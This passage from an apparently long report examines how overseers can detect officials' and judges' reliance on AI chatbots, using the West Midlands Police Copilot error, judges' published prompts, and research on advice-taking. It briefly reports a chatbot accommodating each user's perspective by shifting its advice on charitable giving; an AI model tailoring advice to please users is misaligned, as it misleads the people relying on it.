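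His account of a Google search may have been true but incomplete. In his later letter he wrote that the intelligence manager had used Copilot in addition to a Google search by the force's football officer. An overseer who asks only whether "the force" used AI may get an honest answer from someone who knows about only one of the two searches. She should ask each person who contributed to a report which tools they used, and check the access logs for the relevant days. Staff may also use AI without thinking of it as AI. James Arrowsmith, a lawyer quoted in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026), pointed out that it has entered workplaces through search engines and browser plug-ins.

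None of the inspection, parliamentary or conduct reports discloses whether anyone recovered the Copilot history. Some record evidently survives, because Guildford could give the exact date of the search and the committee could connect Copilot with the Amsterdam claims. That record may be the email to the silver commander. If the manager pasted the whole answer into the email, an overseer could match text against it almost as well as against the log, although the email might not include the prompt.

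The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. If the manager used a personal account, the force's Copilot records might not include the chat, a gap like the one left by ministers' private accounts. The force has since blocked all access to Copilot, according to LBC.

The IOPC may establish more. By 26 August 2026 its investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, including emails and intelligence research, and it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from "AI searches" and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The plural "searches" suggests more than one query. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

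### Why errors are easier to trace

If Copilot had correctly named Maccabi's last match in the UK, hardly anyone would have asked where the police got it. It could have come from a newspaper, a football database or an officer's memory. A match that never happened has far fewer possible sources, so an overseer who finds one in a report can look for whoever or whatever invented it. Mapmakers have used the same principle, adding fake streets to their maps so that they can recognise copies.

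However, people can rarely identify the source of an error from the error alone. Guildford's first two explanations were possible, since a person can invent a match on social media and a search engine can find the post. Someone inside the force had to connect the West Ham match with Copilot.

An exaggeration is harder to trace than an invention because several people may have badly described the real event behind it. The figure of 5,000 officers is an example. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 officers in Amsterdam, and that in the call they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. The West Midlands officer may have confused the two. Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption". Copilot could also have produced it, and we can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right.

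Slant is even harder to trace to a chatbot, because each sentence may be true. In a press release on 16 October, the police cited "current intelligence" and the violence in Amsterdam to explain the ban. The release did not mention the danger to Maccabi's supporters or the likelihood of wider protests. The force told Cooke that it left these out to avoid raising tension in the city. A chatbot asked to summarise the risks could have produced the same emphasis, and without a log or a witness, nobody could tell from the text whether one had.

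Errors are therefore overrepresented among known cases of officials using AI. Suppose officials copy 1,000 chatbot statements into reports, and 100 of them are false. Overseers trace 40 of the false statements because they look odd, and 10 of the true ones because someone happened to keep the chat. Errors then make up 40 of the 50 known cases, or 80%, although only 10% of the statements were false. Someone who judged by these cases would overestimate how often chatbots are wrong. They would also probably overlook accurate but one-sided answers, which may affect decisions more because nobody has a reason to correct them.

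One remedy is to make officials declare their use of AI whether or not anything goes wrong. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate's full report, published in September, recommends this for members of safety advisory groups. The inspectorate also wants police chiefs to add quality checks to intelligence work that uses AI. A declaration would let an overseer trace both true and false statements to AI, provided staff know when they are using it and admit it.

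### Confirmation bias and the direction of cause

Cooke's main explanation for the police's errors was confirmation bias. According to Jacques, the inspectorate defines this as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes. In policing, it can mean looking for evidence that supports an existing view. If officers already believed that Maccabi's supporters were dangerous, that belief may have led them to accept Copilot's claims. Someone who sees only the claims and the recommendation could easily assume that the claims came first.

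The errors fit this explanation fairly well. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report. Apart from the West Ham match, all of them made the disorder in Amsterdam look worse or the supporters look more threatening. If each error had been equally likely to exaggerate or understate the danger, the chance of all seven exaggerating it would have been 1 in 128. That figure overstates the case, because several of the errors may share a source and Cooke was not listing a random sample.

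A slanted answer from Copilot could have produced the same pattern even if the officers who read it had no prior view. The better evidence for confirmation bias is that the police had accurate information and did not use it. According to the written report, Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into a river. The official Dutch reports, which the police had assessed, describe one Maccabi supporter being thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Copilot may have introduced the false version, but that doesn't explain why officers who had the Dutch reports kept it.

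Confirmation bias explains the mistake about the West Ham match less well. In early September the police were still planning to admit away supporters, and the match did not support a case against them. Carelessness is a simpler explanation, and the committee found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

Cooke also found that bias affected both how the police reached their recommendation and how strongly they presented it. The finding about presentation is easier to support, because he could compare the letter and the written report with the Dutch accounts. The finding about how the police reached their recommendation depends on what the commanders believed before 7 October, and the record contains little evidence of that.

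Bias and AI influence can also occur together. An officer already worried about violent supporters may ask Copilot for examples of their violence, receive a list that includes false ones, and become more certain. The wording of the Amsterdam query would help show whether this happened. "What happened at the Ajax match?" would suggest that any slant came from Copilot or its sources, while "How did Maccabi fans attack Muslims in Amsterdam?" would suggest that the officer supplied much of it. An investigator who finds the query should also check its date, because a leading question typed on 10 October could not have produced the preference the police stated three days earlier.

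## Judges who published their prompts and explained how they used the answers

A few judges have been more open about their use of chatbots than West Midlands Police. They printed their questions and the chatbot's answers in their rulings and explained how they had used the answers. An overseer who reads such a ruling has both a log and the judge's explanation, and has to work out how much of the explanation to believe.

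### Kevin Newsom and the trampoline

Kevin Newsom is a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court. In 2024 he wrote two concurrences (separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the result) about asking chatbots what words mean. The first was in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided in May. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and the court had to decide whether his insurance covered the work. The policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word.

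By his own account, Newsom began with dictionaries, which left him unsure whether landscaping had to involve plants or serve an aesthetic purpose. He then looked at photographs of the trampoline. Nothing in them struck him as landscaping, but he couldn't explain why. Midway through this work, one of his clerks asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer included paths and fences as well as plants, and practical as well as aesthetic purposes, which matched Newsom's impression of the word.

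They then asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and it answered that it could be. Newsom also tried Google's Bard, which replied that the answer depended on the definition and was "a matter of opinion".

The log alone would show a judge asking a chatbot a disputed question in his case and getting a "yes". Newsom's account makes this much less alarming. Snell lost despite the "yes" because the court decided the case on a different ground: he had said in his insurance application that he did not build recreational or playground equipment. Newsom also came to think the trampoline question might have been a mistake, since chatbots are better suited to describing how people use a word than to applying it to particular facts. He wanted to treat their answers as extra "datapoints" alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation.

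The log could not have shown that he consulted dictionaries first, or that he later had doubts about one of his questions. The photographs had inclined him against calling the work landscaping. ChatGPT's second answer pointed the other way, so if it influenced him, it would have moved him towards counting the trampoline as landscaping. He never had to settle the point, and his account leaves out which way he was leaning by the end, the information an overseer would most want.

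### Thirty answers about physical restraint

Newsom was more systematic in the second case, the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had robbed a shop by pointing a gun at the cashier, without touching him. The sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court's earlier decisions had applied this to robbers who used only a gun. Newsom agreed that he had to follow those decisions but thought they were wrong.

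He asked the free version of ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". The answer described limiting someone's movement with physical force or a device, which was roughly what he had assumed. He worried about accepting it just because it agreed with him, so he asked Claude twice. Claude's two answers differed slightly, which surprised him. On 9 August 2024 he put the same question ten times each to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, opening a new chat each time. He printed all 30 answers in an appendix. A clerk also queried an OpenAI model with its "temperature", a setting that controls how much its answers vary, turned down to zero.

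Newsom concluded that the answers had a "common core", which was that physical restraint requires tangible force, applied through bodily contact or some device. He claimed only an "auxiliary role" for chatbots in interpreting legal texts.

The result of the case supports Newsom's claim that the chatbots' answers carried little weight. The court upheld Deleon's longer sentence, although the chatbots' definitions favoured him. The answers probably didn't determine Newsom's opinion of the earlier decisions either. Two other judges on the panel, Robin Rosenbaum and Nancy Abudu, also thought those decisions were wrong. Rosenbaum, considering the same case and the same law, reached that view using dictionaries and didn't mention a chatbot in her opinion.

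Newsom printed the answers, so readers can also check his summary of them. The summary is mostly fair, but four of Claude's ten answers list blocking a person's path as a form of physical restraint, and blocking requires neither contact nor a device. This would hardly have helped the prosecution of a man who pointed a gun across a counter, but it could matter in a robbery where someone stood in the doorway.

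It is harder to check whether Newsom printed everything. He recommends full disclosure of both queries and answers, partly because it makes it harder for a judge to shop around for a convenient reply. That works only if the disclosure is full, and nobody outside his office can tell whether he tried other wordings first. He does admit that he didn't recall exactly why he had asked Claude a second time, and that he realised afterwards he had done so in the same chat, where the first answer could have affected the second. Someone tidying up the record would probably have left these details out. An export from his accounts would be better evidence that the record is complete.

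### Juan Manuel Padilla's four questions

On 30 January 2023 the Colombian judge Juan Manuel Padilla issued a ruling about an autistic boy in which he used ChatGPT. The boy's mother had brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, to make his health insurer stop charging fees for his therapy and pay for his transport. A municipal judge had largely ruled in her favour in December 2022, and the insurer appealed to Padilla, who upheld the decision.

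Padilla's ruling contains four questions he asked ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers. He asked whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant a *tutela* in such cases, whether charging the fees is a barrier to healthcare, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. ChatGPT broadly answered yes each time. On the second question, which was close to the one Padilla had to decide, it said a judge would probably grant the *tutela* if the fees were shown to harm the child's right to health, but that each case depended on its facts.

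Padilla wrote in the ruling that he was using AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted". He added that the aim was to save drafting time, after checking the information, and not to replace the judge's decision. La Página reported that he gave a similar explanation on the radio soon afterwards, but its headline was *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico con la ayuda de robot* ("First legal case resolved in Colombia with the help of a robot").

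### How the Constitutional Court decided who had made the ruling

Colombia's Constitutional Court took up the case because it was novel. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, the judges asked whether Padilla or ChatGPT had made the decision, and whether the reasons for it were sound or came from the chatbot's errors and biases. If ChatGPT had replaced Padilla, the decision would have violated the parties' right to due process.

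The court relied heavily on the sequence of reasoning in Padilla's ruling. He first set out the position he would defend, then the constitutional rules and a precedent with similar facts. He applied these to the boy's case and concluded that the fees were a barrier to healthcare. He announced only after this that he would question ChatGPT and copy out its answers. The court also took a statement from Padilla, who insisted that he had consulted ChatGPT after making up his mind. It concluded that ChatGPT had not replaced his reasoning and that his use of it did not invalidate the ruling.

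The conclusion is probably right, but the order of the ruling is weak evidence for it. Judges can write the sections of a ruling in any order, so Padilla could have questioned ChatGPT first, been persuaded, and then written the legal analysis that appears above the answers. The printed exchanges have no timestamps to rule this out. His statement can't settle it either, because the court called for it in August 2023, almost seven months after the ruling, and by then he had a decision to defend. The phrase "the decision adopted" is somewhat better evidence because he wrote it before anyone had challenged him, although he wrote it for publication.

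Padilla would very likely have decided the same way without ChatGPT, and the other judges' rulings are better evidence of this. The municipal judge had already exempted the boy from the fees and ordered the insurer to cover transport to his therapy. Padilla only had to decide whether the insurer had given a good reason to overturn that ruling, and he found that the insurer had not shown that the mother could afford the costs. The Constitutional Court later upheld the exemption and extended the transport order.

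Court staff also ran a replay test on 8 March 2024, comparing ChatGPT's answers with the ones Padilla had received. Such a test can show whether a later version of the chatbot gives similar answers, but not whether Padilla read the originals before or after he decided.

ChatGPT may still have influenced his published reasons, even though the outcome stayed the same. By his own account it extended his arguments, so the ruling would have contained fewer of them without it. If he came to rely on the added arguments, ChatGPT influenced his reasons, but if he added them only for show, this was uptake without influence.

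At least one addition was doubtful. ChatGPT attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, Colombia's national development plan for 2014 to 2018. The Constitutional Court based the exemption on two other laws, from 2011 and 2013, and a decree from 2022. Padilla had promised to check the information, but the wrong law is still in his ruling. Readers can discover this because he printed the answers in full; they could not have done so from his assurance alone.

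Even the printed answers may not be exact copies. In the first, the Spanish word for "benefit" appears as the non-word "beneficuento". Chatbots seldom misspell common words, so somebody may have retyped the answer.

### What judges have to disclose

The Corte Constitucional found that Padilla had not fully met the duties of transparency and responsibility, although he had protected the boy's privacy by keeping personal details out of his prompts. It set out twelve principles for judges and court staff who use AI, including transparency, verification, human control and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance within four months and to send the judgment to every court. The council then sent all judicial staff a circular with a link to the judgment and a plain-language guide (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024).

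Elsewhere the duties can be much lighter. California's Rule of Court 10.430, adopted in 2025, requires courts to have a policy on generative AI if they allow its use. The policy must require disclosure when a work the court gives the public is entirely AI output. That requirement would not have covered Padilla's ruling, most of which he wrote himself, or Newsom's concurrences. The rule does not require anyone to publish prompts, and it covers judges only in tasks outside their role of deciding cases.

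An overseer would learn more from a rule that required judges to provide every prompt and answer, with times, and a sentence on what they did with each answer. Writing that sentence takes little effort, but its accuracy depends on judges knowing what influenced them.

### Whether people know their own reasons

A judge can be honest about a chatbot's influence and still be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked about it directly.

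Another of their studies is closer to the situation of someone who has just read a chatbot's answer. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning that pair made them more likely to name Tide. Across several sets of words, memorising the pairs doubled the share of answers they were meant to prompt, from 10% to 20%. But when the students explained their answers, they rarely mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. A minister who has read a chatbot's paragraph on surgical safety might likewise explain that safety is obviously the main issue.

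Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own judgements by working out a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in a study published the same year. Participants read about a job applicant and judged her, then rated how much each detail, such as her looks or a spilled cup of coffee, had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how much each detail would matter. For most of the judgements, the participants' ratings were closer to the outsiders' guesses than to the real effects. If that holds for judges, Newsom's explanation of what swayed him may be little better than a well-informed colleague's guess.

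Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticised this work in 1978 because many of the effects appear only when researchers compare groups. Each student saw only one set of words and could not know what she would have answered after seeing another. Smith and Miller thought it more useful to ask when people can report their reasons accurately, since they clearly can sometimes. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected to the stockings study in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). Shoppers who looked at the pairs from left to right may have compared each one with the last and slightly favoured the newer. Position would then have affected their choice only indirectly, and they could truthfully deny that they had chosen a pair for its position.

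Experiments on "choice blindness" avoid some of these problems because the researchers know what each person chose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting those who later claimed to have suspected something. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

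In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions, which are closer to public policy than faces are. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with a set of statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them on the form. When participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

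These results show that people can give fluent reasons for choices they did not make, but not that people's reasons are usually false, since in ordinary life nobody swaps the answers. The participants also had little at stake, and a few may have noticed the swap but been too polite to mention it. A judge who had spent weeks on a case would surely notice if someone reversed her ruling, but she might not notice that a point she thinks she took from a precedent came from ChatGPT.

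Careful questioning seems to help. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. Participants then detected the swap in 80% of those cases. An investigator who asks an official to describe step by step how they reached a decision may therefore get a better account than one who asks, "Did the chatbot influence you?"

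### Notes made at the time

Stated reasons are most reliable when someone can check them. Newsom's claim that he consulted dictionaries first could be checked against a browser history or a clerk's notes. His claim that ChatGPT's definition matched what he had already assumed is harder to check, because he reported the assumption only after reading the answer. People who learn an answer tend to overestimate how much of it they knew beforehand.

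A note written on the day avoids some of the problems of memory. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report fairly accurately what they are thinking about during a task, but much less accurately when they later explain why they did something. Newsom, for example, was a careful witness with the answers in front of him, and he still couldn't recall why he had repeated a question.

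But an explanation given soon after a decision can still be wrong. The shoppers in the stockings study explained their choices within moments and still didn't mention the stockings' position. A judge who writes "ChatGPT did not affect my decision" could be making the same error, whether the note is written a minute or a year later.

The most valuable note is the one a judge writes before she sees the chatbot's answer, because it only has to record what she thinks. Suppose she writes at 10.00 that she will exempt a child from fees but is undecided about transport. At 10.20 she asks a chatbot about both. At 10.40 she writes that she will order transport too, that the answer's point about missed therapy persuaded her, and that she ignored a law it cited because she couldn't find it. Without relying on her explanation, an overseer can see that her view on transport changed within 40 minutes and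 her view on fees did not. Experiments on advice use the same before-and-after comparison to measure how much people rely on it. If Padilla had written a note before consulting the chatbot, the Constitutional Court would not have needed to use the order of his paragraphs to infer the order in which he reached his views.

The overseer needs the judge's original note, with a timestamp she can't alter, rather than a version typed up later, as the West Midlands officer's notes of the Dutch call were. A judge who expects scrutiny could also write her "before" note after consulting the chatbot, so the overseer should compare the note's timestamp with those in the log.

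Even an honest first note may change what it is supposed to measure. A judge who has written down her view may be less willing to change it, so the chatbot would appear to influence her less than it influences colleagues who write nothing down.

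## Experiments on taking advice and the need for a first opinion

Researchers who study advice have long asked people to record a first opinion, usually as a number, much like the "before" note a judge could write. In a judge-advisor experiment, the "judge" is whoever has to decide, not necessarily a judge in a court. That person gives a first estimate, sees some advice and then gives a final estimate. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people advised by several AI systems, used this procedure. Participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence from one to seven. They then read the AI's prediction and explanation, and gave a second prediction and confidence rating.

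### Weight of advice

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe three common measures of reliance. The simplest is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, but this includes people who thought the same beforehand. "Switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice is for answers on a scale, and measures how far someone moves towards the advice:

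weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a city official expects 40% of residents to use a new bus route. A chatbot puts the figure at 60%, and she settles on 55%. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the advice:

(55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the chatbot's figure. The weight is negative if she moved away from the advice and more than 1 if she overshot it.

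*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people tended to stick too closely to their first estimates. Recent results with AI vary. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people making forecasts gave an employer's AI tool a weight of about 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79).

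The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, so the pathology researchers left such cases out. An overseer would also have to leave out cases where an official already agreed with the chatbot, even if its answer made her much more certain.

The formula also attributes all the movement to the chatbot, including any that came from second thoughts or from another adviser. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports that when participants saw recommendations from both an employer's AI and a personal one, their final forecasts put a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the employer's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. Suppose the bus official combines her sources in the same way. She starts at 40, the city's chatbot recommends 60, and a chatbot on her own phone recommends 80. Her final estimate is about 58.6. An overseer who has only the city's log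 would calculate a weight of 0.93 and conclude that she had adopted the city chatbot's advice almost completely, when its actual weight was 0.37.

### When the first estimate is missing

A chatbot log usually contains the advice, and the overseer can often find the final decision elsewhere, but the official's first estimate may not be recorded anywhere. An overseer who knows only that the chatbot recommended 60 and the official chose 55 cannot tell what estimate the official started with.

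| First estimate | Movement towards the advice | Distance to the advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | −5 | 0 | Undefined |

The weight falls from about 0.92 to 0 as the first estimate rises from 0 to 55. The final estimate of 55 is close to the chatbot's 60, but without knowing the first estimate we can't tell whether the official relied on the chatbot.

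Filling the gap with an average from an experiment assumes the reliance that the overseer wanted to measure. The pathologists' weight of 0.51 would put the official's first estimate at about 50, and the forecasters' 0.65 would put it at about 46. The weight may also depend on that missing first estimate. Research reviewed in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people often discount advice more when it is further from their first judgement, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed.

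Sometimes the prompt contains a first opinion. If the official writes, "I think about 40% will use it. Does that sound right?", the overseer has a number to start from. But the chatbot has the number too and may adjust its advice to suit her.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found a large adjustment of this kind in an experiment on charitable giving. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested an average of only £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The researchers concluded that the model had accommodated each user's perspective.

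This can make weight of advice badly misleading. If the official mentions 40 and the chatbot, influenced by that figure, suggests 42, she gets a weight of 1 by accepting it, even though she moved only two points. It also limits the replay test, because an overseer who resends only the question may get advice that the official would not have received in conversation.

### Inferring reliance from repeated decisions

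Without knowing an official's first opinion, an overseer can still count how often the official agrees with an AI, but the count overstates reliance. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows this with a model of court judges who see a computer-generated risk score. Suppose a judge would have agreed with the score's recommendation in 70 of 100 cases without seeing it, and follows it in 6 of the other 30. She agrees with the recommendation 76% of the time but changes her decision in only 20% of the cases where she would have disagreed.

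To separate agreement from reliance, the overseer needs to estimate what the judge would have done unaided. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a way to estimate this from repeated decisions made with and without AI. They recruited 60 people online to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "dog", "chair" and "airplane". Each person classified 256 images, 192 with an AI's suggestions on the screen from the start and 64 without. They built three versions of the AI, one less accurate than people on average, one about as accurate and one more accurate, and assigned 20 people to each.

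The unaided answers allowed the researchers to estimate each participant's skill and each image's difficulty. From these they calculated the chance that a given person would have identified a given image correctly without help. Their model then assumes that people keep their own answer if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with some probability. When the AI is right, this gives:

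chance of a correct final answer = u + (1 − u) × r

Here u is the chance of being right unaided, and r is the chance of switching to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. Suppose people of a certain skill identify a blurry dog 60% of the time unaided, and 90% of the time when the AI correctly suggests "dog". The suggestion raises their accuracy by 30 percentage points out of a possible 40, so r is 0.75. The researchers let r vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the version of the AI.

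To check the method, they ran a second experiment in which 75 other people answered before seeing the AI's answer, so any switch was visible. The pattern was similar, with people switching more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall, though the exact rates differed somewhat. Because the two experiments used different people, the results support the method's account of the average participant better than its estimate for any one person.

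### Why one official's decisions do not fit the model

The model requires many decisions of the same kind, but an official's important decisions are few and dissimilar. A health minister may close one hospital, set one budget and appoint one regulator in a year. Even if she chose the regulator unaided, that choice would reveal almost nothing about how she would have handled the hospital on her own.

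The difficulty estimates also depended on other people having seen the same images. About 15 participants saw a typical image without AI, and 45 saw it with AI. But only the minister decides whether to close the hospital, and there is no agreed right answer to compare her decision with. The model also relies on the assumption that people of equal skill tend to give the same unaided answer, but two equally able ministers may disagree about the hospital because one cares more about travel times.

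In the experiment, AI suggestions accompanied randomly chosen images. Officials choose when to consult a chatbot, and they may do so mostly when a decision is difficult or when they want support for a decision they already favor. A difference between their aided and unaided decisions could therefore come from the kind of problem rather than the chatbot's influence. The image classifier also gave everyone the same suggestion for a given image, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on the official's prompt.

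The method is more promising for routine work. A housing office that assesses thousands of similar applications could switch its AI off for a random quarter of them, as Tejeda and colleagues did with their images, and compare the results. There were enough humanities grants to do this, but there was no comparison group because Fox asked ChatGPT about every grant that staff had marked "N/A".

Later models need less data from each person. *Mix and Match* sorts decision-makers into types, each with its own way of using AI, so a few decisions may be enough to suggest a person's type. An overseer would still need data from many comparable people to define these types, and a minister might not fit any type.

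### Signs of reliance in the conversation

An overseer might hope to recognise reliance from how the official behaves in the logged conversation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for such signs among 77 people who worked with a chatbot containing planted errors. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting the planted errors that survived in the summary and travel plan, and by comparing the rankings participants made with the chatbot to those they made alone.

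Frequent copying was one of the clearer signs of over-reliance. While planning the trip, over-reliant participants typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Less reliant participants did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. No one who began by reading the task carefully was in the highly over-reliant groups.

Liu and colleagues used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, copying and pauses, and a chatbot log would not include most of this. An overseer can detect some of the copying by comparing the chatbot's answers with the official's documents, but cannot tell how carefully she read her own papers first.

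Even with the extra data, the signs were too weak for a reliable test. The analysis produced 154 clusters of similar behaviour, of which 54 were consistent enough to keep, and only 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance. The researchers considered their data insufficient for a predictive model and noted that time pressure (participants had 15 minutes for each task) or low motivation could produce the same behaviour.

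Follow-up questions are mixed evidence of independence. In the survival task, Liu and colleagues found a group of nine highly over-reliant participants who paused and then challenged the chatbot, with questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One said they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so challenging it was less likely to help than it might be elsewhere.

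*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) suggests the opposite. Participants who saw wrong answers with consistent explanations agreed with them most and were the least likely to ask a follow-up question. The study compared types of answer, so it doesn't show that the individuals who asked questions were the ones who resisted the wrong answers. Together, the two studies suggest that challenging a chatbot is decent evidence of doubt but poor evidence of what the person did about it. The Everett employee who disputed ChatGPT's summary of public comments got a revised answer, while the participant in the survival task gave in.

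Requests for sources have a similar problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 189 of 308 participants never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on one in all four tasks that offered them. But people also check answers elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants consulted other AI tools and others searched the web. An official's chat may contain no request for a source because she checked the answer in a law library.

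The best evidence on whether prompts reveal how people use a chatbot's answers comes from a university programming course. In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Yoo and colleagues (2026) analysed 79 students' conversations with a chatbot together with every edit to their code. They divided the work into 427 segments and rated how actively students asked for help and how actively they used the answers. Pasting in the assignment's instructions counted as asking passively, and pasting the chatbot's code straight into the program counted as using the answer passively.

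Students who asked more actively also tended to use the answers more actively, but the association was very weak (0.092, where 0 means none and 1 is perfect). The ratings for asking and for using the answers differed in 46% of the segments. One student repeatedly pasted in the instructions and then wrote the code independently, which no one could have known from the prompts.

Jin and colleagues also excluded 11 chat logs because the students had copied code from somewhere else, presumably another chatbot. Someone who saw only the course chatbot's logs could easily have thought these students were working independently. Someone who saw only an official's work logs could make the same mistake if she kept her serious questions for a private account.

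Detailed advice in a log may also have had little effect on the official's decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the AI advisers shared more facts than human ones and more often gave opinions and justified their recommendations. Yet final donations did not differ between people advised by the AI, by a human or not at all. Some participants may have given more because of the AI and others less, which would leave the average unchanged. Still, the result is a good reason not to measure influence by the length or quality of a chatbot's answers.

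The official's attitude to the chatbot is also weak evidence of how much it influenced them, since an official who is rude to ChatGPT may still follow its advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, but relied on it just as much.

### Reliance and over-reliance

Reliance is over-reliance only if it goes beyond what the AI can do well. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. If a chatbot correctly warns a minister that her plan breaks the law and she abandons the plan, she relied heavily on the chatbot but was probably right to change her mind.

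Weight of advice can't distinguish good reliance from bad. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved towards the AI's advice whether doing so would improve or worsen their assessments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants who got no sources answered correctly 72.7% of the time when the chatbot was right and 19.5% of the time when it was wrong. A general willingness to follow the chatbot would explain both figures.

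People can also be selective about which advice they follow. In the image experiment, even the AI that was less accurate on average than people improved their results, because they followed it mainly when they were unsure and it was confident. Tejeda and colleagues compared the participants' average pattern of accepting and rejecting advice with thousands of possible patterns, and it ranked in or near the top 10% for all three AIs. But most people are good at recognising dogs, and the participants saw the correct answer after every image, which is feedback a minister rarely gets.

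To identify over-reliance, an overseer has to assess both the advice and the official's response to it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novice programmers, examined each query, the chatbot's reply and the resulting change to the code. It classed users as over-relying if they applied code based on a misconception that the chatbot had confirmed, and as under-relying if they ignored a helpful reply. It classed users who rejected harmful advice as relying appropriately on their own judgement.

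This works for factual claims in official documents. West Midlands Police over-relied on Copilot when they repeated its invented football match, even though the match probably made no difference to their recommendation. It is harder to apply to a question such as whether to close a hospital. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging open-ended uses by their outcomes, including whether the person achieved her goal. The outcome of a public policy may take years to appear, and a well-judged closure can still turn out badly if a flu epidemic fills the remaining hospitals. An overseer could more fairly ask whether the official checked the claims that mattered, given the time she had.

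### Asking officials to record a provisional view

A department could supply the missing first opinion by turning the judge's "before" note into a form that officials fill in before and after they consult AI. A useful form would ask which option the official prefers, how strongly she prefers it on a scale from 0 to 100, how confident she is, and her main reason. The overseer could then calculate a weight of advice if the chatbot had recommended a figure, or at least see whether the official's preference or reason had changed.

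The form should record confidence because a chatbot can affect a decision without changing the estimate. If the bus official starts at 55 with little confidence and ends at 55 feeling certain, the weight of advice is 0. But she may now approve the route without commissioning the passenger survey she had planned.

The form would not show whether a change was caused by the chatbot or by something else, such as a colleague's remark between the two entries. It would also miss any influence from before the first entry, such as a chatbot's answer that reached the official through a civil servant's briefing. She may also have no initial view to record, because people often ask a chatbot about subjects they know little about. A number she invented to complete the form would be a poor baseline.

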